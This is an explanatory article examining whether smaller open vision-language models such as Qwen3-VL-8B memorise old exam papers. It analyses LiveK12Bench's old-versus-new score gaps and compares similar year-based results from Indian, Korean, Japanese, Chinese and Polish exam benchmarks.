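# Memorisation and capability in smaller open multimodal models on exam questions

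## What is compared when a model sits an old exam and a new one?

A multimodal model, which many researchers call a "vision-language model", is an AI system that takes images as well as text and answers in text. School exams are a convenient test for these models because the questions mix prose, formulas and diagrams and come with marked answers. But exam papers circulate widely after pupils sit them, so a model's training data may include both the questions and the answers.

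One way to look for memorisation is to give a model exam papers from two dates and see whether it does better on the older ones. In *LiveK12Bench*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Chinese high school papers. All five scored higher on papers from around June 2025 than on papers from March 2026. The difference was largest, at 7.0 points, for Qwen3-VL-8B, the smallest open model in the group. Wang and colleagues say this is consistent with the hypothesis that smaller models rely more on memorisation when they can. Judging that interpretation requires knowing what goes into each score.

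### How developers build an open multimodal model

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but the training data usually stays private. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a typical three-part design, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical features. A small "merger" network compresses each two-by-two block of features into one token, the same kind of unit as the word fragments a language model processes. The language model then takes in the image and text tokens together and writes the answer. The encoder has 300 to 400 million parameters, so in the 8-billion-parameter version nearly all the parameters are in the language model.

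The Qwen team started from Qwen3, a language model it had already trained on text. It first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more. After this pre-training, the team fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million example questions and responses, then used distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model), and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

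*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes training the image encoder and language model together as the usual method today; an earlier method trained only a small connector and left the rest unchanged. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family has no image encoder and instead feeds raw image patches into the language model through a single layer of 35 million parameters.

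Developers also build on each other's language models. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B are all built on Qwen3-8B, and the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, names the same base for its model. If an exam question was in Qwen3's training text, all four models started out with that exposure, so they are not four independent cases.

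### How exam papers enter the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) call contamination text-only if a question's text, with or without its answer, appears in the language model's pre-training text, and cross-modal if the question's text and image appear together in the later multimodal data. They found that contamination sometimes begins in the text-only stage, before the model is trained on images.

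The simplest way for exam questions to enter training data is through the open web. *TestHallVQA* (2026) collected 995 mathematics, physics and chemistry exam PDFs from one publicly accessible website, and a developer's crawler could collect the same files. Questions can also enter through scanned and typeset pages. The Qwen team converted 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 4 million internal documents to machine-readable text. StepFun did the same with about 80 million pages from books and academic papers. Neither report gives the number of exam pages among them.

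Question banks are more direct, since they pair each question with its answer. Qwen3-VL's pre-training data include over 60 million school and undergraduate exercises. StepFun's include about 15 million education samples. These range from school subjects to driving tests and accountancy exams, and draw on licensed exam materials, open problem sets and images of real papers. *K12Vista* (2025) built a bank of about 300,000 questions by running exam PDFs through text-recognition software and splitting the output into structured records. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merged more than 200 existing public datasets into 24 million training samples. Outsiders can also add material after a model's release. *FlipVQA* (2025), for example, extracted illustrated questions and answers from textbooks and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on them.

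The last route is synthetic and distilled data. The Qwen team used a strong reasoning model to generate more than 12 million worked solutions to problems with images. StepFun gathered millions of prompts from open collections and had an internal frontier model answer them. The questions in such data can come from real exams even though the solutions are newly written. A teacher model that has memorised an answer can also pass it on to a student model whose developers never handled the exam paper.

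Google DeepMind removed benchmark questions from Gemma 4's pre-training data, and StepFun dropped fine-tuning samples that matched a benchmark exactly or shared a 64-unit sequence with one. These filters cover only known benchmarks. Developers would have no reason to filter out an ordinary school paper from June 2025 until a researcher built a test from it, which may happen a year later. Matching is also less effective when questions have been reworded. The Qwen team translated exercises between Chinese and English and standardised the answers, and a search for the original wording would miss the new versions.

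### What counts as a smaller model

"Smaller" models here have roughly 2 to 10 billion parameters. The boundary is a convention. StepFun calls models under 10 billion "lightweight", while the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks small multimodal models in a class that goes up to 15 billion. The range used here includes the 2B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL (B for billion) and the later Qwen3.5-4B.

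Describing the size of some models takes two parameter counts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 lists the 26B-A4B version at 25.2 billion parameters in total, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. The active parameters include eight experts out of 128, plus one that is always on. The model runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter one, but it can store information in all 25.2 billion parameters. For a question about memorisation, that capacity matters at least as much as speed, so calling it a 4B model would put it in the wrong size group.

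Gemma 4 E2B raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. It has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion including its embedding tables, which hold a separate entry for every token at every layer and are used only for quick lookups. It is a smaller model by either count, but its rank by size depends on which count is used.

### Exposure, recall, format and skill

People who say that a model "has seen the exam" may mean any of four things.

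- **Exposure** is a fact about the training data: the question was in there.
- **Recall** is a fact about the model: it can produce the stored answer.
- **Familiarity with the format** covers what carries over from other papers of the same kind, such as the usual phrasing or the way the options are set out.
- **Ability** is what the model needs for an equivalent question it has never met.

Memorisation here means answering from a stored question or answer in a way that would fail on an equivalent new question. A model can also remember an answer that it could have worked out, in which case remembering it doesn't raise the model's score.

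A model may have seen all or only part of an exam question during training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) separates cases where only the question leaked from cases where the answer leaked too. When a question includes a picture, the model may also have seen the picture without the question. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) examined MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. At least 6.6 per cent of its questions used an image from datasets that developers often train on, but only 2.2 per cent matched such a dataset in both image and question. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of open models of mostly 7 to 8 billion parameters, treats its image-matching results as a sign of shared sources, not of duplicated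 pictures.

Song and colleagues ran an experiment that separates some of these. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, and it scored 61.4 per cent on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they added 1,340 of the test questions to the training data, the score rose to between 69.4 and 71.5, depending on where in the data the questions were placed. They then shuffled the answer options as a perturbation test, which compares scores on a question and on a changed version that needs the same skill. The contaminated models' scores fell to between 66.9 and 68.1, while the clean model's score stayed the same. So about a third of the gain depended on the order of the options. The rest may also be memorisation, since a model can remember the words of an answer as well as its letter.

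A separate run added 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training portion instead of its test portion. The score still rose by about three points, to 64.3, even though no test questions had leaked. Part of an exam score can therefore come from practising on questions from the same source.

### The old-new gap and the claim about size

The old-new gap is a model's score on older papers minus its score on newer ones. A positive gap means the model did better on the older papers. The claim about smaller models needs two such gaps, as these invented scores out of 100 show:

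| | Older papers | Newer papers | Old-new gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 62 | 55 | +7 |
| Large model | 90 | 86 | +4 |

The large model is far ahead in both columns, by 28 points on the older papers and 31 on the newer. That makes it the better exam candidate and has no bearing on which model leans more on old material. The claim about size concerns the difference between the gaps:

(62 − 55) − (90 − 86) = 7 − 4 = 3 points.

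Adding five points to both of the large model's scores would increase its lead, but its gap between older and newer papers would still be 3 points smaller than the small model's. If the large model had instead scored 96 on the older papers and 86 on the newer ones, it would lead by even more on the older papers, but the claim would be false because its gap of 10 points would exceed the small model's 7. The 3-point difference that the claim is about can also be calculated from the large model's lead, which shrinks from 31 points on the newer papers to 28 on the older ones.

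The gap between a model's scores on old and new papers can reflect both memorised material and a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes the difference in difficulty if it affects both models equally. For example, if the older papers were 4 points easier for everyone, that would account for the large model's whole gap but leave 3 points of the small model's gap unexplained.

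This only works if an easier paper helps both models by the same number of points, and there is little reason to expect that. On the newer papers the large model has 14 points left to gain and the small model has 45, so easier questions could raise the small model's score more even without memorisation. The two models may also come from different developers, in which case the small one may have had more exam papers in its training data, and the difference would be due to the data rather than size.

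### Why the newer papers have to postdate the training data

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of the training data. For Gemma 4 that date is January 2025. An exam that teachers wrote after the cutoff cannot be in the training data. As Wang and colleagues put it, models "cannot learn from future exams". Exposure and recall cannot affect the score on such an exam, though ability and familiarity with the format still can. The newer score therefore estimates what the model can do without recalling the questions.

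The method is older than multimodal exams. A survey by Ravaut and colleagues traces it to 2023, when Roberts and colleagues tested the text models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on programming problems from before and after their training cutoffs. They found a link between whether the earlier problems appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and whether the models solved them. The survey also cites later work by Cao and colleagues, in which models did not always score lower on programming tasks from after the cutoff.

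The comparison works only if the older papers predate the model's training cutoff and the newer ones postdate it, so which papers count as "old" depends on the model. Papers from June 2025 and March 2026 both postdate Gemma 4's pre-training data. If a Gemma 4 model did better on the June papers, memorisation from pre-training could not be the reason. Qwen3-VL's technical report appeared in November 2025, and downloaded weights do not change afterwards, so the model cannot have trained on the March 2026 papers. It may have trained on the June 2025 papers, but stated cutoffs are often too imprecise to tell.

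Teachers sometimes rework old questions for new exams, and Wang and colleagues say that using new exams reduces contamination but does not eliminate it. A model that has memorised the original questions may therefore also gain marks on the new exam, in which case the gap between its old and new scores would understate its reliance on memorised answers.

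## What did the study behind the claim about smaller models find?

The claim comes from half a sentence in the results of an appendix to *LiveK12Bench*, which Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent published on 26 May 2026. Most of the paper is about whether multimodal models can sit a full school exam under realistic conditions. The appendix tests whether the benchmark's use of recent exam papers reduces contamination.

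### The papers and the models

LiveK12Bench has 2,124 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. To build it, Wang and colleagues ran Chinese high school papers through text-recognition software. A language model then split the output into separate questions, each with its pictures, point value, correct answer and full worked solution. Multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions are usually worth up to 5 points, and open-ended questions 5 to 20.

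Wang and colleagues tested twelve models on the March 2026 exam papers. For comparison, they gave five of the models 358 questions drawn from exams released around June 2025, with the same mix of subjects and of text-only and illustrated questions. The five were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B.

### How the Overall Exam Score works

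The appendix compares the models on a measure called the Overall Exam Score, which gives marks for reasoning as well as for answers. The calculation starts from three numbers for each question:

- V is the question's point value on the original exam.
- O is the number of points the model earns for its final answers. If a question has several parts, they share the points equally.
- P is the process score, which is V minus three points for every reasoning error.

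Wang and colleagues give answers and reasoning equal weight, so the score for one question is:

score = 0.5 × P × (O ÷ V) + 0.5 × O

The Overall Exam Score is the sum of these scores divided by the sum of the point values, times 100.

Suppose a 12-point question has three parts, and a model gets two of them right but makes one reasoning error. Then O is 8 and P is 9, and the score is 0.5 × 9 × (8 ÷ 12) + 0.5 × 8 = 7 points. Without the error, the score would have been 8.

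A wrong answer gets no points under this formula, however good the reasoning, because O is then zero. A fully correct answer loses 1.5 points for each reasoning error, which is a large share of a 5-point question but a small share of a 20-point one. A model can therefore score higher on older papers without getting more questions right. For example, if it answers a 5-point question correctly in both years but makes one reasoning error in the newer paper, it gets 5 points for the older question and 3.5 for the newer one.

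Wang and colleagues used other language models to do the marking. They chose three judges at a time from a pool of four models to check final answers, so that no model marked its own work. Another panel of models compared each solution with the standard one and looked for three kinds of error: misreading the question or its figure, adding an unsupported assumption, and drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. A model that had memorised the standard solution could therefore gain on both halves of the score.

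The judges seem fairly reliable. Two PhD students marked a sample of solutions for process errors, and the panel's agreement with them was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The students' agreement with each other was 0.92. The ranking of models by process score also stayed nearly the same across subjects, question types and difficulty levels. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the judges were equally strict on the 2025 and 2026 questions, though there is no obvious reason to expect a difference.

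Correct answers with faulty reasoning are also common on new questions, so they don't by themselves show memorisation. One subset of LiveK12Bench collects 2026 questions that models often answer correctly through flawed reasoning, which Wang and colleagues call "lucky guesses". On this subset, drawn from exam papers released after the model, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.7 out of 100 for outcomes and 44.2 for process. With equal weights, its overall score should be about 62, but the published figure is 50.9. The formula may not fully describe how Wang and colleagues calculated the scores.

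### Scores on the June 2025 papers

The table gives each model's Overall Exam Score on the June 2025 questions, with the old-new gap in brackets. The last row shows the average of each model's four gaps.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.0 (+5.0) | 95.6 (+5.3) | 93.4 (+7.9) | 95.9 (+8.1) | 87.5 (+10.3) |
| Physics | 87.4 (+3.7) | 88.7 (+0.8) | 76.2 (+3.5) | 88.7 (+3.3) | 62.3 (+5.5) |
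| Chemistry | 73.5 (+2.4) | 81.0 (+4.3) | 49.6 (+5.4) | 79.5 (+7.7) | 43.5 (+4.2) |
| Biology | 75.0 (+0.9) | 83.2 (+4.6) | 55.5 (+1.8) | 73.9 (+0.7) | 53.4 (+7.9) |
| Mean gap | +3.0 | +3.7 | +4.7 | +4.9 | +7.0 |

All 20 gaps are positive, ranging from 0.7 points (Kimi K2.5 in biology) to 10.3 (Qwen3-VL-8B in mathematics). Every model has its largest gap in mathematics, where the average gap across the five models is 7.3 points, compared with 3.4 in physics and 3.2 in biology.

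Qwen3-VL-8B has the largest gap in mathematics, physics and biology. In chemistry it comes fourth out of five, and Kimi K2.5's gap is almost twice as large. Qwen3-VL-8B's lead in the mean gap depends heavily on biology, where its gap is 7.9 points and Kimi K2.5's is 0.7. Across the other three subjects, their mean gaps are nearly equal, at 6.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.4 for Kimi K2.5.

Each of the four subjects has only about 90 of the 358 questions on average, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can noticeably change a gap. Qwen3-VL-8B also has the lowest score in every subject, so it has the most room to improve on an easier exam. A separate calculation is needed to tell whether its gap is still the largest after accounting for both factors.

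### How Wang and colleagues interpret the gaps

Wang and colleagues call the comparison a natural experiment. They write that because they sampled both sets in the same way, the sets "control everything except the release time of the source exams". They take the higher scores on the older papers as evidence of contamination, and report that the gap is consistent across subjects and model families. They say the results "confirm the causal premise" of their benchmark, that models cannot learn from future exams, and conclude from this that regularly adding new papers reduces the risk of contamination.

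The study's claim about model size is more cautious. It calls Qwen3-VL-8B's large gap "consistent with the hypothesis that smaller models rely more heavily on memorization" when they can. That wording is fair, but other hypotheses fit the same numbers.

The claim that only the release time differs is too strong. Wang and colleagues matched the two sets by subject and by the use of images, but they don't report matching them by difficulty, even though their questions have difficulty labels. Easier papers in June 2025 would also produce 20 positive gaps. They also didn't look for the June questions in any training data or test whether a model could recall them. They list each model's release date but not its knowledge cutoff, so it is unclear whether all five could have seen the older papers.

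### One small model

The evidence on size comes from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is the only small model of the five tested. The developers of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro have not published those models' sizes. The other two models are open, so "the smallest open model" means the smaller of those two.

The other is Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model. A later update of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists it as having one trillion parameters, with 32 billion active per token. That is 125 times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-8B has, or four times as many counting only active ones. The models also differ in how they were trained. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, whereas the Qwen team added image training to an existing language model. Each developer also chose its own data, and either may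 have collected more Chinese exam papers than the other.

Kimi K2.5 came out about four months later, in January 2026, so its developer had more time to include the June 2025 papers in its training data. If the developer did include them, the model's smaller gap would slightly support the size hypothesis.

Wang and colleagues could have made a better comparison within the Qwen3-VL family. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes four dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 235 billion in total. All six use Qwen3 language models and follow the same training stages. The 32B and 235B versions were both tested on the March 2026 exam papers, but Wang and colleagues report no June 2025 scores for either and don't explain why.

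Those two models would have been especially useful because they are almost equally good at the newer papers. Their accuracy, the share of questions with a correct final answer, looks like this next to that of the 8B version:

| Accuracy, March 2026 | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.6 | 66.6 | 62.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.7 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 86.7 |
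| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.5 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 85.5 |

The 32B and 235B models are never more than 1.5 points apart, so they have about the same room to improve. If the 32B model had a clearly larger gap in accuracy than the 235B model on the same papers, differences in room to improve or in the developer's choice of data would be unlikely to explain it. If all three Qwen models had gaps of around 7 points, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as their training data, than the small size of one of them.

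The same appendix could have included other pairs. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are lighter counterparts of three models that were tested on the older exam papers, and all of them were tested on the March 2026 set. Their exact sizes are also unknown, but three more comparisons, each between models from the same developer, would have shown whether the lighter model usually has the larger gap.

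### No accuracy figures for the older papers

For the June 2025 questions, Wang and colleagues published only the Overall Exam Score. They give no accuracy figures and no separate scores for outcomes and process. This matters because the choice of measure changes how the small model compares with a larger system, as the March 2026 results for GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B show:

| March 2026 | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
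|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, accuracy | 82.7 | 70.9 | 59.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy | 79.6 | 66.6 | 62.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5, Overall Exam Score | 85.5 | 72.7 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Overall Exam Score | 77.2 | 56.8 | 39.3 | 45.5 |

Qwen3-VL-8B gets more chemistry and biology questions right than GPT-5, but GPT-5 has the higher exam score in both subjects. The exam score gives more weight to long questions and deducts marks for reasoning errors, and Qwen3-VL-8B has a lower process score than GPT-5 in all four subjects.

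Its 7.9-point gap in biology could therefore have several explanations. The model may have answered more of the older questions correctly, as it would if it had memorised the answers. It may have answered about as many correctly but made fewer reasoning errors, or it may have done better on a few questions that carry a lot of points. Accuracy on the 358 questions would help to distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues must have had the marks for individual answers, since the exam score depends on them.

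### Later papers and the public data

The public release does not include the older questions from June 2025, which researchers would need to repeat the comparison. Wang and colleagues published their code and data in late May 2026, and the data contain only a March 2026 set and a May 2026 set, each in Chinese and in English translation. At the start of June, Hugging Face, which hosts the data, listed about 4,230 entries, or roughly 2,115 questions in each language. The lead author had posted no other dataset there.

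The code page had no leaderboard and no scores for the May 2026 papers. The paper's Hugging Face discussion page had no comments on 28 May, only two days after publication.

The May 2026 set could still help show how much a small model's score varies from one set of papers to the next without new memorisation. Qwen3-VL-8B came out before either of the 2026 sets, so it cannot have trained on the questions in their new form. Any difference between its scores on the two must come mostly from difficulty, chance or reused questions. If those scores were also several points apart, a 7-point gap between June 2025 and March 2026 would be less remarkable. Testing the 32B and 235B models on the same papers would show whether the smaller model's scores vary more even without new memorisation. The questions and the weights of all three models are public, so another research group could run this test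 without Tencent's help.

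## Do other exam collections show the same pattern?

Researchers have compared models across exam years in India, Korea, China and Poland, and their results give little support to the idea that smaller models rely more on memorising old exam papers. In the Indian data, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did slightly better on the newest paper, and the model whose score fell most has 400 billion. In the Korean data, smaller models tended to have larger gaps between their scores on the old and new papers. But both Korean papers came out well before the models did, so the difference can't be due to one paper being too new to memorise.

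None of the multimodal studies below has all three of these features: yearly scores for small and large models from one developer, an exam paper that postdates the models' training data, and small-model scores well above guessing.

### India's engineering entrance exam

*mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) contains 1,460 questions in English and Hindi from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The questions cover physics, chemistry and mathematics and come from the 2019 to 2025 exams. The models received each question as a screenshot, so they had to read the text as well as any diagram. Accuracy is averaged over ten runs.

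Of these questions, 1,270 come from 2019 to 2024 and 190 from the exam of May 2025. That exam took place after every known model cutoff. Mukherjee and Ghosh list the cutoffs of Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL-235B as unknown. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 16 models in their year comparison, with open models first, in order of size.

| Model | Parameters | 2019–2024 | 2025 | Old-new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
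| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7B | 10.6 | 12.4 | −1.7 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 8B | 8.1 | 9.2 | −1.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8B | 10.6 | 12.5 | −1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 14B | 16.0 | 16.1 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 16B (3B active) | 9.9 | 11.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 29.5 | 30.6 | −1.1 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 30B (3B active) | 18.9 | 18.8 | +0.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 78B | 22.0 | 23.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B (17B active) | 40.9 | 37.1 | +3.8 |
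| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235B (22B active) | 44.5 | 45.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B (17B active) | 52.0 | 43.8 | +8.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | not published | 19.3 | 17.6 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not published | 82.4 | 80.5 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 81.7 | 77.4 | +4.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | not published | 77.4 | 72.7 | +4.7 |
| GPT-5 | not published | 84.8 | 79.5 | +5.3 |

This result is the reverse of the one on Chinese school papers, where Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest gap. Here the three smallest models all have negative gaps, and only Llama 4 and the closed models have clearly positive ones.

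The small models' improvement on the 2025 paper is probably not real. Random guessing also scored 1.1 points higher on that paper, because more of its questions are multiple-choice with a single correct option (34 per cent, against 26 per cent in earlier years). After adjusting for this, the models' scores rose by less than one point. Such small changes are hard to interpret because these models score close to guessing on both sets, but their scores on the older papers would be higher if they had memorised many of the answers.

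Comparing models from the same developer also gives no sign that smaller models have larger gaps. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick have the same cutoff and number of active parameters, but Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters and a gap more than twice as large. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-78B have nearly equal gaps, as do the two InternVL3.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of Google's two models, has a smaller gap than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

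Mukherjee and Ghosh also tested GPT-5-mini but left it out of the year comparison. It scored 75.3 per cent on the full set and 71.3 per cent on the 2025 questions, which implies about 75.9 per cent on the older ones. The gap between older and 2025 questions is therefore about 4.6 points, slightly smaller than GPT-5's 5.3.

One explanation for the overall pattern is that the 2025 paper was harder. A harder paper would lower the scores of strong models but would hardly affect models that were mostly guessing. This fits the results for the closed models and the smallest open ones. It doesn't explain why Llama 4 Maverick is about 7 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-235B, a model at a similar level, on the older papers but 1 point behind it on the 2025 paper.

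Maverick may have had an advantage on the older papers, perhaps from memorised questions. Or Qwen3-VL-235B may have had one on the 2025 paper, since the model came out in September 2025, three months after the organisers released the answers. Mukherjee and Ghosh argue that the answers did not leak into training, because Qwen3-VL-235B and Grok 4 Fast, both released after the answers, did no better than earlier models. But Grok 4 Fast has a listed training cutoff of November 2024, so its training data could not have included the exam. That leaves only Qwen3-VL-235B as evidence for their argument, and it had the highest 2025 score of any open model.

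Mukherjee and Ghosh draw different conclusions about memorisation in their main text and in the caption to their results table. In the main text, they treat the falls of 2 to 5 points in the leading closed models' scores as a sign that any overlap with the training data is modest, and they attribute the small rises in open models to chance. In the caption, they write that the closed models "suffer more from training data memorization than open alternatives".

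The caption and the main text both describe the open models as stable or improving, but the scores of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick fell. Maverick's score fell the most of any model's, so the results don't separate open models from closed ones. The caption also treats a fall in score as proof of memorisation, though a harder exam could cause one too. The scores support the main text better than the caption.

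The use of screenshots and two languages may hide some memorisation. A small model may have memorised the English text of a question and still not recognise it in an image or in Hindi. Language matters for some models. InternVL3.5-30B answered 23 per cent of the 2025 questions correctly in English but not in Hindi, and 6 per cent correctly in Hindi but not in English. The year comparison combines the two languages, so a gap that existed only in English would look smaller than it is.

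### Korean and Japanese licensing exams

The Korean data have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Most of the small models score well above guessing, and several model families include both small and large versions, but neither exam paper is newer than the training data.

*KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports how 51 multimodal models scored on five-option questions with images from the Korean Medical Licensing Examination. It gives separate results for the two most recent years in its collection, 2022 (147 image questions) and 2023 (157). The models' average score rose from 55.0 per cent on the 2022 questions to 57.7 per cent on the 2023 questions. When Choi and colleagues added the text-only questions and applied the official pass marks, 15 models passed the 2022 exam and 20 passed the 2023 exam.

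The next table gives image-question scores for 17 versions of general-purpose open models. Each entry shows 2022 score → 2023 score, with the old-new gap in brackets. "Instruct" versions usually answer directly, while "Thinking" and "Reasoning" versions first work through a problem at length.

| Family | 3B or 4B | 7B or 8B | 14B to 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 43.4 → 41.8 (+1.6) | 47.0 → 52.7 (−5.7) | 63.5 → 69.6 (−6.1) |
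| Qwen2.5-VL Instruct | – | 39.3 → 50.7 (−11.4) | 56.2 → 66.2 (−10.0) |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 41.3 → 47.6 (−6.3) | 53.4 → 53.5 (−0.1) | 71.9 → 79.8 (−7.9) |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 63.7 → 66.5 (−2.8) | 73.7 → 77.5 (−3.8) | 79.7 → 84.9 (−5.2) |
| Gemma 3 | 31.3 → 33.5 (−2.2) | – | 55.5 → 56.7 (−1.2) |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | 42.9 → 41.4 (+1.5) | – | 54.1 → 63.1 (−9.0) |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | 49.1 → 48.4 (+0.7) | – | 74.9 → 76.2 (−1.3) |

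Most of the gaps are negative, but the larger models improved more. On average, the seven versions with 14 to 38 billion parameters gained about 6 points from 2022 to 2023, and the ten smaller versions gained about 3. Relative to the larger models, the smaller ones did about 3 points better on the older paper. All of the smaller versions except Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 4B show this pattern when compared with the largest version in their own family.

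That difference between small and large models is about as large as the one behind the original claim. In LiveK12Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B's mean gap exceeded the average of the other four models by 2.9 points. The Korean difference appeared even though all of the models could have trained on both papers. The 2022 paper had a year longer to circulate, so memorisation could still play some part. A simpler explanation is that the 2023 paper happened to include more questions that only the larger models could answer. The same could be true of any two exam papers, including those that Wang and colleagues used.

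The Qwen3-VL rows are especially relevant because they compare the 8B model with a larger one from the same family. The 8B model's gap is 7.8 points larger than the 32B model's for the Instruct versions and 1.4 points larger for the Thinking versions. Each question is worth about 0.7 points. The two differences vary this much even though the size ratio is the same in both pairs and all the models took the same two papers, so a difference of several points in a single pair is weak evidence that size affects the gap.

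Japan's licensing exams could provide a larger comparison. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 recent questions, 2,579 of them with images, from exams for 11 health professions, including physicians, pharmacists and midwives. The questions cover 2021 to 2025 for eight professions and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. The main results combine the years, so they don't show any gap between scores on older and newer questions, but other researchers could calculate one from the released files, which are organised by profession and year.

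The models in the Japanese study include three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 9, 27 and 397 billion parameters (17 billion active in the largest), which scored 41.8, 57.6 and 63.6 per cent respectively on the image questions. Qwen3.5 came out in 2026, so even the 2025 exam papers may be in its training data. A proper test would need a later exam. Splitting the existing results by year could still show how much the difference between small and large models varies between exam papers.

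### Yearly trends in Chinese and Polish national exams

The largest drop in accuracy between old and new exams comes from another collection of Chinese school exams. *MDK12-Bench* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 141,320 questions in six subjects, from primary school mathematics to the end of high school. The questions date from 2016 to 2025 and are labelled by difficulty. Average accuracy fell from the oldest exams to the newest by 12.3 points on easy questions, 13.4 on medium ones and 11.6 on hard ones.

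These falls are larger than any of the five mean gaps in LiveK12Bench, but they cover about a decade instead of nine months. Older exam papers have had many more chances to enter training data over that time, and school courses may also have changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer exams contain new concepts and rewordings that are less familiar to the models. Unfamiliar content would lower scores even if a model had never memorised an exam answer. Zhou and colleagues also altered the questions in a separate test, and accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average.

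Accuracy fell at all three difficulty levels, which makes it less likely that the drop came only from the newer exams having more hard questions. This is an advantage over the comparison in LiveK12Bench. But the labels help only if they mean the same thing in every year. If "hard" means hard compared with other questions from that year, the labels would not reflect a general rise in difficulty.

The averages don't show whether model size affects the fall in scores. An average fall of 12 points could mean that every model lost 12 points, or that small models lost 18 and large ones 6. Zhou and colleagues tested two pairs of models that could help settle this. Across all years, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.3 per cent and the 72B version 67.5, while InternVL2.5-8B scored 54.6 and the 78B version 64.6. All four scores are far enough above guessing for a year-by-year comparison to be informative. It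 would also need to separate exam papers from before and after each model's cutoff, since a steady decline over ten years could have many causes.

In *reVISION*, Ciesiółka and Graliński collected more than 39,000 multiple-choice questions from Polish national school and vocational exams and plotted yearly scores for GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the 7B model relied more than the 72B model on memorised questions from older exams, it should fall further behind on recent ones.

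The pattern did not appear in the mechanical, mining and metallurgical exams, which supply about 21,000 of the questions. Ciesiółka and Graliński report that the accuracy of all three models rose and fell together there, though at different levels. The eighth-grade exams gave the same result, but from only 55 questions. On the agriculture and forestry exams, with about 15,000 questions, the models' accuracy declined steadily over the years while human candidates' results improved. That decline could reflect less exposure to newer exam papers, but it was not specific to the small model.

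The middle school exams show a different pattern. The 7B model's score varied from below 20 per cent to about 60 per cent depending on the year, while the 72B model's score mostly rose and fell with the human results. This does not look like a memorisation effect, which should consistently favour older papers. The set has only 327 questions across all years, so each yearly score depends on few answers. The 7B model also strongly tended to choose option B when unsure, so its score in a given year may partly depend on how often B was correct.

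The Polish results count against a large effect of size in the Qwen2.5-VL family, at least on the vocational exams. They can't exclude an effect of a few points, because Ciesiółka and Graliński give the yearly scores only as graphs. Ciesiółka and Graliński also didn't separate exams from before and after the models' training cutoffs. If a model had seen nearly all the exams, its scores could look stable across years even if it had memorised many answers.

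### Polish medical exams without images

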